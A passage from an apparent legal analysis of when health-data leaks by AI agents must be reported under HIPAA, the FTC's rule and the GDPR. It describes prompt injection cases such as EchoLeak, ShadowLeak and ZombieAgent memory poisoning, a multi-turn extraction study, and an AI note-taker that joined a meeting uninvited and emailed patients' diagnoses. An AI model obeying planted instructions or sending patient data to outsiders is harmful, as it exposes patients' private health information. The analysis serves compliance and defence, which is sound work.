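One exception covers unintentional access by a member of the workforce, or by someone acting under the authority of the hospital or vendor. The person must have acted in good faith and within the scope of their authority, and the access must not lead to further impermissible use or disclosure. HHS gives the example of a billing employee who opens an email that a nurse sent by mistake, tells the nurse and deletes it. The exception does not cover an employee who looks up a friend's records out of curiosity.

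Another exception applies when a person with authorised access to PHI inadvertently discloses it to someone else with such access at the same organisation. It would probably apply if a doctor asked an agent to send a summary to a cardiologist but accidentally picked the wrong one at the same hospital, as long as the recipient did not misuse the summary.

The last exception covers disclosures to someone who could not reasonably have kept the information. HHS's example is a nurse who hands discharge papers to the wrong patient and takes them back before the patient can read them. A message from an agent rarely fits, because the recipient gets a copy. A hospital might try to use this exception if a doctor sent PHI to a model provider under a zero data retention term but without a business associate agreement. The disclosure would still violate HIPAA, but the hospital might not have to notify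 anyone if it believed in good faith that the provider could not have retained the text. That belief would be hard to defend if the provider's terms let it keep flagged messages for safety review.

These exceptions also affect the unnecessary look-ups that Lee and colleagues measured. HHS said in 2013 that using or disclosing more than the minimum necessary PHI can be a breach. If an agent opens a patient's social security number during a drug-interaction check, the hospital has to consider whether the look-up was permitted and, if not, whether an exception applies. The exception for unintentional access seems the best fit, but HHS wrote it for people. The hospital could argue that the vendor is the "person" acting under its authority, since HIPAA's definition of a person includes companies. If that argument failed, the hospital might still show a low probability that the number was compromised,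 because only its own business associates had received it.

### When an organisation discovers a breach

The 60-day period under HIPAA starts when the hospital discovers the breach. According to the eCFR, that is the first day the hospital knows about the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a receptionist learns that the portal showed one patient's medications to another, the hospital has discovered the breach, even if the receptionist never tells a manager or the privacy office.

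The reasonable diligence standard could cause problems for hospitals that collect detailed logs from an agent but never read them. If the vendor's software raised an alert and nobody opened it for three months, HHS could argue that a diligent hospital would have discovered the breach on the day of the alert. A log entry does not by itself prove that the hospital should have known about the breach, especially if it is one of millions.

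A vendor that discovers a breach must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must identify each affected patient as far as possible and pass on what the hospital needs for its letters to patients, including the types of information involved. If the agent has copied a patient's words into memory, a search index and several tool requests, the vendor may have to search all of them to find out what leaked.

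The hospital's deadline depends on its relationship with the vendor. If the vendor is the hospital's agent in the legal sense of a representative, the hospital is treated as knowing whatever the vendor knows, and both periods start on the same day. If the vendor is an independent contractor, the hospital's period normally starts when the vendor tells it about the breach. A patient might then wait up to 120 days for a letter without either organization missing its outer limit. HHS said in 2013 that the vendor's status depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to control how the vendor does its work, for example by giving instructions during the job. A company that sells the same portal agent to hundreds of hospitals is more likely to be an independent contractor, but the label used in the contract is not decisive.

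Hospitals can avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring vendors to report incidents within a few days. They should also not treat 60 days as a target, because the rule requires notice "without unreasonable delay". In 2017 Presence Health, an Illinois hospital network, paid $475,000 to settle HHS's allegations that it had notified patients, the media and HHS more than 100 days after discovering a breach. The breach involved missing paper schedules with information on 836 people.

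The FTC's Rule defines discovery similarly, and it also counts what a company's employees and representatives know. Under the GDPR, the 72 hours run from when the controller becomes aware of the breach. EDPB guidelines define awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data, so the controller can first briefly investigate a report of a possible breach. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB considers the controller aware once the processor has done so. If the controller does not yet have all the facts, it can send them to the authority in stages.

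### When a company's own sharing is a breach

Under the FTC's Rule, a company can cause a breach by deliberately sharing data. Wyrick's *Don't call it a breach rule*, an article from a law firm, quotes the definition's central phrase: "acquisition of such information without the authorization of the individual". The definition does not require a hacker or a technical failure. If a health app sends a user's prescriptions to an advertising company without permission, the advertising company has acquired them without authorisation, and the app's maker must notify the user of the disclosure.

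The FTC says its 2024 amendments to the Health Breach Notification Rule clarified that a breach of security includes unauthorised disclosures as well as data security breaches. It had already used this reading against GoodRx in 2023.

Whether a disclosure is authorised depends on what the company told people and what they would reasonably expect. In its 2009 commentary, the FTC said that disclosures buried in a long privacy policy do not give people a meaningful choice. A user who asks a consumer agent to book an appointment has authorised the company to give the clinic a name and a time. The user has much less clearly authorised it to give "depression, HIV positive" as the reason for the visit. If the user has not, the Rule's text seems to make that single booking a breach, which the company would have to disclose to the user and include in its yearly report to the FTC. Agents in the *AgentLeak*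 tests often gave tools sensitive facts that the tools did not need, so a company that followed this reading might have thousands of one-person breaches to report.

Wyrick calls the amended Rule "a backdoor privacy regulation", which is partly true. The Rule requires companies to send notices, but in practice it also restricts sharing, because few companies would want to tell customers that they had shared their prescription data without asking. Supporters can reply that the patient is in the same position whether a company carelessly leaked a diagnosis or sold it. The argument for notification may be stronger when the company acted on purpose, since the patient might want to stop using the product.

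The firm also says that breaches now include *uses* that exceed a person's authorisation. That reading is less certain, because the amended definition mentions only data breaches and unauthorised disclosures. If a company trains a model on health conversations without permission but keeps them on its own servers, the FTC would have to explain who had acquired the information. The FTC would have an easier case if the company had sent the conversations to another company for labelling.

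HIPAA leads to a similar result for a different reason, because it presumes that a hospital's own impermissible disclosure is a breach. The GDPR is harder to apply to deliberate sharing. A controller that sells health data without a legal basis has acted unlawfully, but Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, and the controller's security may have worked as intended. The authority could fine the controller for the sale, but the duty to report within 72 hours might not apply.

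### State breach laws

Every US state has its own breach notification law, which can apply on top of the federal rules. Many of these laws cover only certain combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number, but a growing number include medical information. California's general law covers a person's name together with unencrypted information about medical history, condition or treatment. Since January 2026, it has required businesses to tell affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, half the federal maximum. A separate California law gives licensed hospitals and clinics 15 business days to tell the patient and the state health department about unauthorised access to medical information. A company that runs a consumer agent across the country therefore has to check where each affected user lives, because it may owe notice under state law even if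 its product falls outside the FTC's Rule.

### Proposed changes in the EU

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would require controllers to report fewer breaches. It would also extend the deadline for telling the authority from 72 to 96 hours, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. Controllers would send reports to a single EU entry point, which would also take reports under other cybersecurity laws. The EDPB would prepare standard templates.

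The Commission also wants controllers to report a breach to the authority only when it is likely to cause a high risk. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls the existing threshold "a relatively low bar" and says the new one would match the threshold for telling individuals about a breach. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, in February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline.

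The Council also proposes a 96-hour reporting deadline. Its negotiating position would also revise which breaches organisations have to report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But the Council rejected the single EU entry point. Under a May 2026 version, member states would be responsible for national entry points, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would write guidelines to keep reports consistent (Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*). The June draft, Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave member states more flexibility in setting up the entry points. The October position keeps a national entry point in each country and adds an EU-level information point (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler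 compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026)).

None of these changes is law yet, so controllers must still report within 72 hours and apply the lower threshold. The EDPB has adopted a common reporting template under the existing Article 33. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*, the template has predefined fields and guidance intended to save time, particularly for small organisations without legal staff. The public could comment on it until 5 August 2026.

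The higher threshold would probably make little difference to serious leaks of health conversations. Under EDPB guidelines, controllers should consider harm likely when a breach involves health data, so a company that revealed a named patient's HIV medication to a stranger would normally still have to report it. The change would matter more for uncertain cases, such as a leak of chat titles without names. At present, the authority is notified of many of these cases and can order the company to tell the people affected if it disagrees with the company's risk assessment. With the higher threshold, a company that wrongly rated the risk as moderate might tell neither the authority nor the people affected.

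### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's information because of a bug in an open-source library it used to retrieve stored data. Some users saw the titles of strangers' chats and may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment information for 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, published an explanation on 24 March and said it was notifying the affected subscribers.

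OpenAI did not report the bug to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which found in November 2024 that this violated Article 33 of the GDPR. The Rome court annulled that decision on jurisdictional grounds, so the court did not settle whether OpenAI should have reported the bug.

The Garante's finding is plausible on the facts, since the bug disclosed names and payment details to strangers. OpenAI had no main EU establishment in March 2023, so it could not deal with a single lead authority. Eight days after the bug, the EDPB adopted guidelines under which a company in this position must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. A single EU entry point would help such a company considerably, while the Council's national entry points would probably help it less.

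For health information, the chat titles are a harder case than the payment details. A title such as "HIV drugs and antidepressants" reveals little about anyone without a name attached, but a title that includes the user's name or employer might identify them. If the same bug occurred in a hospital's portal agent, HIPAA would presume a breach, and the hospital would have to examine what the titles contained. The FTC's Rule probably did not cover ChatGPT in 2023, because OpenAI had not yet built health features into it.

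### Shared chats in search results

In July 2025, Fast Company reported that nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results, including some about mental health. The users had created links to their chats and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable. OpenAI called the option a short-lived experiment, removed it and began working with search engines to take the pages down. The following month, Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button published each shared chat on a web page, and Forbes reported that users had received no warning that search engines could find it.

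No regulator appears to have announced a decision on either incident, and neither company appears to have announced that it reported a breach to a regulator. In ChatGPT's case, this may be because the software worked as intended. The user ticked a box and the page became public as described, which is difficult to call a breach of security under the GDPR. Article 25 seems more relevant. It requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. OpenAI could argue that ticking the box was that intervention, but regulators could ask whether people understood what the box did.

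Grok's users had a stronger complaint, because someone who sends a link to a friend does not necessarily intend to publish the conversation. If a product covered by the FTC's Rule worked the same way, the FTC could say that everyone who found the page through a search engine had acquired the information without authorisation. The company would struggle to rebut that with reliable evidence once search engines had copied the page.

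### The AI note-taker at an Ontario hospital

The clearest regulatory response to a leak by an AI agent in a hospital is a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). A doctor who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for a recurring meeting about liver patients, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, on his own device. The tool found the meeting in his calendar, joined it on 23 September and recorded it without notice. The legal scholar Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the AI agent attended even though the doctor had not been to these meetings since leaving.

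The doctors discussed seven patients. Afterward, the tool emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to all 65 people on the invitation, including the former doctor. The information included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital asked recipients to delete the email, and 53 confirmed they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former doctor confirmed he had removed hospital material from his own accounts, but did not respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording.

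On 17 December 2024, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and sent letters to five of the patients. The other two had died. The hospital sent a copy of the letter to one patient's estate trustee. The other patient had no known trustee, so the hospital placed a copy in that patient's record.

The commissioner's office treated the incident as a breach under Ontario's health privacy law and recommended further measures but imposed no penalty. It said the hospital, as custodian of the information, should have asked Otter.ai directly to delete it. It also told the hospital to deal with the 12 unconfirmed recipients, check that departing staff lose access to calendar invitations, and require meeting hosts to approve each participant. The office did not criticise the 85 days between the meeting and the letters.

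The delay would have been a serious problem under HIPAA or the GDPR. The tool sent its email soon after the meeting, so staff who opened it could have known the same day that an unapproved service had recorded their patients. Under HIPAA, their knowledge would count as the hospital's, and the 60 days would have ended in November. An EU hospital would normally have had 72 hours to report once it was reasonably certain what had happened.

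A US hospital would also have found it hard to rebut HIPAA's presumption of a breach. The exception for authorised colleagues might cover some of the doctors who still worked there, but it would not cover Otter.ai or the former doctor. The transcript named patients and their diagnoses, and an outside company had acquired it. Recipients' deletion of emails would count as mitigation, but the hospital had no confirmation that Otter.ai had deleted its copy.

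## Whether a leak caused by prompt injection must be reported

The AI note-taker in Ontario sent out patients' diagnoses without anyone attacking it. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants the instruction, but the operator's own agent still sends the record. If identifiable health information reaches the attacker, the operator will usually have to report the leak under whichever of the three regimes applies. The operator's duty is less clear when nobody can tell whether any information left.

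### The argument that these leaks are reportable

The argument for reporting has four steps:

1. Identifiable health information reached an outsider.
2. No legal rule and no consent from the patient allowed this.
3. HIPAA and the FTC's Rule presume a breach in these circumstances, and the GDPR requires a report unless a risk to people is unlikely.
4. The operator must therefore notify, unless it has evidence that rebuts the presumption or shows that a risk is unlikely.

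The security firm HALOCK writes that if prompt injection makes an AI system leak PHI, "that is considered a HIPAA breach", and that the notification period starts when the organisation discovers the attack. The first claim is probably right for most leaks, but it leaves out the hospital's chance to show a low probability of compromise. The period actually starts when the organisation discovers the breach, which may be well after someone notices the attack. Censinet, another security vendor, writes more carefully that an unauthorised disclosure "can set off" duties to assess and notify.

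The first step can fail if the information does not identify anyone. An attacker who plants text in an email to a particular patient already knows whose medication list comes back, but one who plants it on a public web page may receive a list from an unknown visitor. A list of two common drugs with no name might not be identifiable. But the agent could easily add a name or date of birth, so the operator has to find out what it sent.

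A hospital would have difficulty challenging the second step by calling the leak incidental. HIPAA permits incidental disclosures, such as a visitor overhearing a nurse, if the hospital has taken reasonable precautions, but HHS describes these as limited by-products of a permitted use. It is hard to describe sending a patient's medication list to an attacker as a by-product of checking a prescription.

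### Flaws that researchers have disclosed

Much of the public evidence about prompt injection comes from researchers who found a flaw and told the vendor. In January 2025, the startup Aim Security found one, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions, and Copilot might then collect internal information and pass it on without the user clicking anything. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim published its findings in June, after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

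An attacker could have reached chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk but that there was no evidence attackers had targeted any of them. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected and did not need to do anything. HALOCK nevertheless lists EchoLeak as an actual breach and says that millions of organisations did not know about it, although the opportunity to steal data does not prove that anyone stole it.

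Microsoft issued an advisory about EchoLeak, but no hospital appears to have notified patients because of it. A hospital that used Copilot at the time could still have asked Microsoft how it knew that customers were unaffected. The American Medical Association's *HIPAA Breach Notification Rule* tells physicians to take an active role in evaluating improper uses and disclosures, so they shouldn't rely on a vendor's press statement alone. Microsoft's assurance would be good evidence if it had searched its logs for signs of the attack, but much weaker if it meant only that nobody had complained.

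The security company Radware found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search a user's email as well as the web. In Radware's demonstration, hidden text in an email made the agent look up an employee's name and address and send them to an outside server. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025 and saw no sign that attackers had used it. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the problem and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Insurance Journal (2025) gives 3 September as the date of the fix. The month's difference could matter to an organisation working out how long its data were exposed.

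ShadowLeak was especially hard for businesses using ChatGPT to investigate because the agent sent the information from OpenAI's servers, leaving no trace on the businesses' own networks. OpenAI does not appear to have notified users of a breach, which is consistent with it having found no exploitation.

*The Silent Global Breach* (2026), a report by HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, describes a flaw that could have had more serious effects. The flaw involved an unnamed AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes, which documented visits for more than two million patients a week. HiddenLayer's researchers found in autumn 2025 that hidden instructions in an imported medical record could make the scribe exploit a faulty PDF service. An attacker could then have reached passwords, customers' systems and transcripts of every consultation from the previous two weeks.

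Despite its title, the case study describes no attack by anyone other than the researchers, and it doesn't mention any notice to hospitals, patients or regulators. It is also unclear whether the researchers opened real transcripts. If they did, the vendor's US customers had to assess that disclosure, even if the researchers meant well. If the researchers obtained only a password, the hospitals would have a better argument that nobody had acquired PHI, but they would still need to check whether anyone had used the password.

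### What regulators have said

HHS and the FTC do not appear to have said publicly whether a leak caused by prompt injection must be reported. No breach notice filed with a regulator appears to name prompt injection as the cause. The lack of such notices is weak evidence that these leaks have not happened, because an operator may not detect a leak and public notices often describe the cause in general terms. The FTC's public list covers only reported breaches that affect at least 500 people, so smaller leaks would not appear on it.

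In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which lists prompt injection among threats from "unauthorised processing". That category includes disclosing data without a legal basis, valid consent or express authorisation. The guidance also tells organisations to integrate their agents with their procedures for meeting breach obligations. This supports the second step of the argument, but the AEPD was classifying threats and did not decide when a leak meets the GDPR's reporting threshold. A&O Shearman notes that the same guidance lists "shadow-leak", meaning silent exfiltration, under authorised processing. So the category alone doesn't determine whether an organisation must report a leak.

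Four data protection authorities published papers on AI agents between November 2025 and March 2026, according to the Turkish law firm Egemenoglu. In Hong Kong, which is outside the three regimes, the privacy commissioner listed data breaches from prompt injection among five risks in an alert of 16 March 2026, according to the technology company UD (2026). These publications make it harder for an operator to argue that a prompt injection attack was unforeseeable, but they are not rulings on a real leak.

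### Valid permissions and the user's own agent

Permission to read a chart for a prescription check does not include permission to send it to a stranger, even if nobody broke in and the agent opened the chart with a valid account. HHS's *FACT SHEET* on ransomware describes a similar case, in which an employee using an encrypted laptop clicks a malicious link and the ransomware opens a file of PHI with the employee's own level of access. HHS treats this as an impermissible disclosure and presumes a breach.

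The objection has more force under the GDPR, which defines a personal data breach as a breach of security. A company could say that its passwords, encryption and access controls all worked. However, security under the GDPR includes protecting data against unauthorised disclosure, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions has failed to do that. The Dutch magazine Computable describes a data breach as access to personal data that is not allowed or not intended. It says an employee who enters personal data in a chatbot causes a breach if the employer's rules forbid it, but not if they allow it, though the use may still be unlawful. By that definition, a prompt injection leak is a breach, since neither the hospital nor the patient intended the attacker to have the data.

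The Dutch authority has seen an increase in breach reports involving workplace chatbots, according to Pinsent Masons. The duty to report does not depend on fault, so a company that took every reasonable precaution against prompt injection may still have to tell the authority about a successful attack.

The FTC's Rule depends on what the patient authorised. In version B of the running example, the patient asked for a drug-interaction check and an appointment, and neither request authorised the company to give the medication list to an attacker. A consumer company might also object that the patient's own agent sent the patient's own data, because the patient chose the agent, linked the hospital records and asked the question, but those choices didn't authorise the disclosure either.

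Users can play a larger part in the leak by giving the agent the attacker's instruction themselves. Check Point Research described a ChatGPT flaw that attackers could have exploited through prompts that people copy from websites offering better results. The information at risk included medical assessments that the model had written. A user who pastes such a prompt hasn't meaningfully authorised the disclosure if they don't know the prompt will send their conversation to somebody else.

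The company would have a better argument that the user authorised the disclosure if its agent had displayed the exact message and recipient and the user had pressed "send". Even then, the attacker might have lied about the recipient's identity. Radware noted that an attacker using ShadowLeak could present a server as a "compliance validation system". Consent to send a medication list to a pharmacy does not cover sending it to a stranger pretending to be one, so the company should check what the user saw before treating the disclosure as authorised.

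Some leaks may have no operator to report them. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people give full access to their own computers, including email and files. In February 2026 the Dutch authority warned that it poses major data breach risks, PPC Land reported. If a patient runs OpenClaw at home and it sends out their files, the patient has no duty to notify themselves, and there may be no company that held the record. If a hospital employee uses it on patient files and they leak, the hospital has to assess the leak.

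### Data that nobody read, kept or logged

It does not help the operator much if the stolen information stays unread in a server's log. HIPAA's third factor is whether anyone acquired *or* viewed the PHI, and an attacker who has a copy has acquired it. The GDPR covers unauthorised disclosure whether or not anyone reads the data. Under the FTC's Rule, the company would struggle to rebut the presumption of acquisition if the attacker controls the server.

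The operator has a stronger case for not reporting if the message never arrived, for example if the attacker mistyped the address and the log shows a failed connection. A hospital could then show a low probability of compromise, a consumer company could probably rebut the FTC's presumption, and a controller could conclude that a risk was unlikely. But the operator should also check whether the agent disclosed anything before the failure. Osborne Clarke, discussing the Spanish guidance, points out that an agent's call to an external tool may be a partial disclosure. If the agent had already sent the medication list to an outside search service, that service may hold a copy even though the attacker received nothing.

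The three regimes could lead to different results if the recipient was a security researcher who deleted the data. Researchers often test flaws on their own accounts or on invented records, so no patient's information leaks. But a researcher might accidentally obtain the HIV patient's medication list, report the flaw and delete the list. Under HIPAA, the researcher's identity and a credible written assurance would both support a low probability of compromise. Under EDPB guidelines, a controller can also consider whether it can trust the recipient, so it might only need to document the breach.

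The FTC's Rule has no similar risk test. The researcher acquired the list without the patient's authorisation, and deleting it later does not change that. The company would seem to owe the patient a notice, even though the patient faces little danger. This is strict, but the patient may want to know that the product could leak their records.

Deciding whether to report is hardest when logs are missing. Suppose a hospital can see that its agent read planted text and then contacted an unfamiliar address, but cannot see what the agent sent. HIPAA puts the burden of proof on the hospital, so it would have to report the incident unless other evidence made a disclosure of PHI unlikely. If the hospital knows only that its agent was vulnerable, it has not yet identified an impermissible use or disclosure, and the presumption of a breach does not apply.

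A hospital with worse logs may find fewer breaches to report, which gives operators less reason to keep good ones. HIPAA partly counters this by requiring hospitals to record system activity and by treating them as knowing about any breach that reasonable diligence would have revealed. An investigator cannot reliably make up for missing logs by running the planted text again, because the same agent may behave differently the next time. A&O Shearman says the Spanish guidance identifies this as a problem for audits.

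### Whether HIPAA's staff-error exceptions cover software

HIPAA's exceptions for honest mistakes are difficult to apply to an agent that an attacker has tricked. A program is not a "person" under HIPAA, and it's unclear what good faith would mean for one. To use the exception for unintentional access, the hospital would probably have to rely on the person using the agent or on the vendor.

Suppose a nurse asks the agent to summarise a referral letter, and planted text in the letter makes the agent open another patient's chart under her account. The exception could reasonably cover this access if the chart is not passed on, because the nurse acted in good faith and within her authority. The exception concerns the conduct of the person with authority, not the attacker's, though HHS might object that the attacker caused the access.

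The exception no longer applies once the agent sends the chart to the attacker, because it requires that no further impermissible use or disclosure follow. HIPAA's other two exceptions fit poorly when an outsider has received a copy. Treating software as a "person" would therefore not excuse the most serious leaks.

The laptop example in HHS's fact sheet supports this reading, because HHS presumed a breach even though the employee who clicked the malicious link had also made an honest mistake. The FTC's Rule and the GDPR have no matching list of exceptions for staff errors, although the circumstances can affect whether anyone acquired the data or faces a risk.

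### The comparison with ransomware

A ransomware attacker encrypts an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them, but may never copy or read them. HHS still says that the attacker acquires the PHI by taking "possession or control" of it, and that this is an impermissible disclosure. Prompt injection is similar in one respect, because in both attacks an outsider makes software misuse an authorised user's access.

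The comparison adds little when an agent has sent information out, because the attacker has received a copy. HHS had to read "acquired" more broadly to cover files that stayed on the hospital's computers. The comparison matters more when planted text makes an agent open hundreds of charts and there is no evidence that the agent sent anything out. HHS could then argue that the attacker briefly controlled the PHI through the agent.

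That argument seems weaker for prompt injection than for ransomware. A hospital hit by ransomware loses control of its files because it cannot open them. When an agent reads charts on an attacker's instructions, the hospital can still open them, and the attacker may never learn what they contain. The two cases would be more alike if planted text made the agent delete records or block access to them, which the AEPD lists among the possible consequences of prompt injection.

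Investigators can also learn less from a prompt injection than from malware. HHS suggests that hospitals identify the type of malware, the steps it performs and any attempt to contact the attacker's servers. Investigators can study a ransomware program to learn what it was designed to do, but planted text is only a request in ordinary language, and the agent's response may have depended on the model, the rest of the conversation and chance.

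The fact sheet is guidance, so it has less legal weight than the regulation. ArentFox Schiff's *OCR's HIPAA Guidance on Ransomware Expands Traditional Interpretation of 'Breach'* says that many people in healthcare had not previously considered a ransomware attack a breach. An analysis published by JD Supra points out that HHS says "a breach has occurred" but also lets the hospital rebut that presumption. Allowing a rebuttal is closer to the regulation, and a hospital should be able to do the same after a prompt injection.

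In April, HHS (2026) announced four settlements over ransomware breaches that affected more than 427,000 people. The settlements suggest that a hospital reporting a prompt injection should expect questions about its risk analysis as well as its letters to patients. They concerned the Security Rule, so they do not establish that a court would accept HHS's reading of "acquired".

### Agents that a stranger can question

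An attacker who can talk to an agent can type hostile instructions straight into it instead of planting them in a document. The AEPD calls this "direct" prompt injection and notes that the attacker may be a legitimate user, who is authorised to use the agent but not to attack it. A patient with a valid portal account who extracts another patient's records would fit that description.

Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, tested how much a persistent questioner could extract from an AI agent. Their agent represented a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. For each invented patient, they gave the agent a record and marked the facts it must not share, such as family medical history. Another model played the insurer, planning its questions and adapting them to the agent's answers for up to 100 turns. A third model was given the protected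 fact and checked whether the agent had revealed it.

The most successful of the main strategies extracted family history from 75 per cent of the 20 patients' agents. An older method, in which attempts did not build on earlier answers, succeeded with 15 per cent. In a further test, another strategy's success rate rose from 65 to 90 per cent when a larger model asked the questions. When the questioner had no hostile aim, the agent finished its task in two to five turns without revealing the family history. A hospital that tested only ordinary conversations could therefore have thought the agent was safe.

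The study is evidence that instructions not to reveal a fact may fail under sustained questioning, but its percentages do not predict how often a current hospital product would leak. The sample was small, and the agent used Qwen 2.5 32B, a model well behind today's best. The protected facts were also in the agent's prompt, whereas a portal can withhold other patients' records from the model.

The researchers also counted protected facts that the questioner could infer. The questioner correctly identified mental health conditions in 70 per cent of cases when its confidence threshold was 90 per cent. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner inferred depression. A hospital that searched its transcripts only for the word "depression" would have missed this disclosure. The prescription is itself PHI, so the hospital would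 have a disclosure to assess even without the inference, but the inference makes it more sensitive.

The questioner also guessed conditions for patients who had none, often after a general discussion of common illnesses. Such a guess is not evidence that the agent disclosed anything about the patient. In an investigation, the hospital should therefore compare the conversation with the patient's record rather than rely on what the attacker claims to have learned.

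### Six cases under the three regimes

The table assumes that any leaked information names a patient, includes HIV medication and reaches someone with no right to it. "Report" means notifying both the patient and the regulator.

| Case | HIPAA | FTC's Rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoned document makes a hospital's agent send out a record | Report | Does not apply | Report |
| A web page makes a consumer agent send out a record | Does not apply | Report, if the company is a vendor of personal health records | Report |
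| A stranger talks a hospital's portal assistant into revealing another patient's data | Report | Does not apply | Report |
| A planted memory leaks data weeks later | Report if a clinical agent leaked it | Report if a covered consumer agent leaked it | Report |
| Researchers show a flaw, but no exploitation is known | No report on that fact alone | No report on that fact alone | No report on that fact alone |
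| The operator blocks an attempt before any data leave | Usually no report, but record a security incident | No report | Usually no report |

In the first case, the hospital's main difficulty may be working out how many patients to notify. A poisoned referral letter could affect the agent each time a clinician asks for a summary of the letter. BJGP Life, a British general practice publication, warns that a successful attack could expose a practice's entire database. Under HIPAA, the hospital must notify everyone whose PHI it reasonably believes the breach involved. The agent may not have opened every chart it could access, but the hospital will need access logs to limit the notices to the patients affected.

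The second case is the planted web page in versions B and C. The page may have affected many other users, so after finding one leak, the company should search for every conversation in which its agent opened that page. The company may need other firms to provide this information. The FTC's Rule requires service providers, such as companies that store data for the vendor, to tell the vendor about breaches they discover. In version C, the leak is likely to create a high risk, so the company must also tell the patient. If the company runs a general chatbot that falls outside the FTC's Rule, a state breach law might still apply.

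In the third case, the hospital might argue that the stranger answered its security questions convincingly. That could help show that its precautions were reasonable, but the leak would still be an impermissible disclosure under HIPAA because the stranger was not the patient. The hospital would also have little reason to trust that someone who had deliberately manipulated the assistant would protect the data.

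In the fourth case, the memory may be planted weeks before it causes a leak. According to SecurityWeek, Radware demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT with ZombieAgent, which could alter the agent's long-term memory so that leaks continued. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The delay between planting and leaking does not make a notice late, because the reporting periods depend on when the operator discovers the breach or becomes aware of it.

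Because the GDPR also covers unlawful alteration, planting the memory could itself be a breach. The controller would then have to report it even if nothing had leaked yet, unless a risk to the patient was unlikely. HHS encourages hospitals assessing ransomware to consider harm to the integrity of PHI, and says that a high risk of such harm may indicate compromise. Under the FTC's Rule, a consumer company's duty to report would start when the information was disclosed.

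After discovering the planted memory, the operator has to check every conversation since the software saved it. It also has to remove copies of the memory, because restoring one from a backup could start the leak again. If the operator finds more leaks after sending its notices, it might have to notify more patients or correct the notices it already sent.

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak belong in the fifth case, based on the public evidence. None of the three laws presumes that someone exploited a flaw just because it existed, but the operator still needs to investigate. If a flaw existed for five months and the operator's logs cover only the last 30 days, finding nothing in them is little evidence that no one exploited it in the first four months. A vendor's report of "no evidence of exploitation" is useful to a hospital only if the vendor explains where it looked.

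A reasonable argument for telling patients about serious flaws anyway is that they may want to disconnect their records. But a notice for every flaw could bury the ones about real leaks, and it might discourage vendors from working with researchers. After the security company Mindgard got Heidi's AI scribe to misbehave, Heidi called the findings an "overclaim" and said no patient data was exposed, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*. If Heidi is right about the data, none of the three laws would have required a breach notice.

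In the sixth case, an attempted prompt injection can be a security incident even when it fails, because HIPAA's definition, which HHS cites, includes attempted unauthorised access, use or disclosure. The hospital must respond to and document the incident, and a vendor must report it to the hospital under its business associate agreement. Neither has to write to patients if a filter removed the planted text before the agent acted on it.

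The answer is less certain if the agent opened the patient's record before the operator blocked the outgoing message. The record did not leave the operator's systems, but opening it served the attacker's purpose rather than the patient's care. A US hospital could rely on the exception for unintentional access, if it applies, or assess the probability that the information was compromised, which would normally be low. An EU hospital should record any unauthorised access internally even if it concludes that a risk to the patient is unlikely. Under the FTC's Rule, a consumer company could point to the blocked message as evidence that no outsider acquired the information.

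## Designs that limit what agents keep and send

Most protective designs either delete conversations so that the company can no longer leak them, or restrict what an agent can read and where it can send information such as a medication list. Limits on storage mainly help companies follow the GDPR's storage limitation principle and keep the deletion promises that the FTC can enforce. Limits on reading and sending mainly help them meet the GDPR's data minimisation principle, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard and the security duties in both laws.

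### Separate health spaces

A separate health space is a part of a product with its own chats, files and agent memory. When the user asks a question elsewhere in the product, the software leaves the health material out of the prompt, so a user's HIV medication should not come up in a chat about restaurants. In the first version of ChatGPT Health, the health space could draw on ordinary chats, but health information could not flow back to them.

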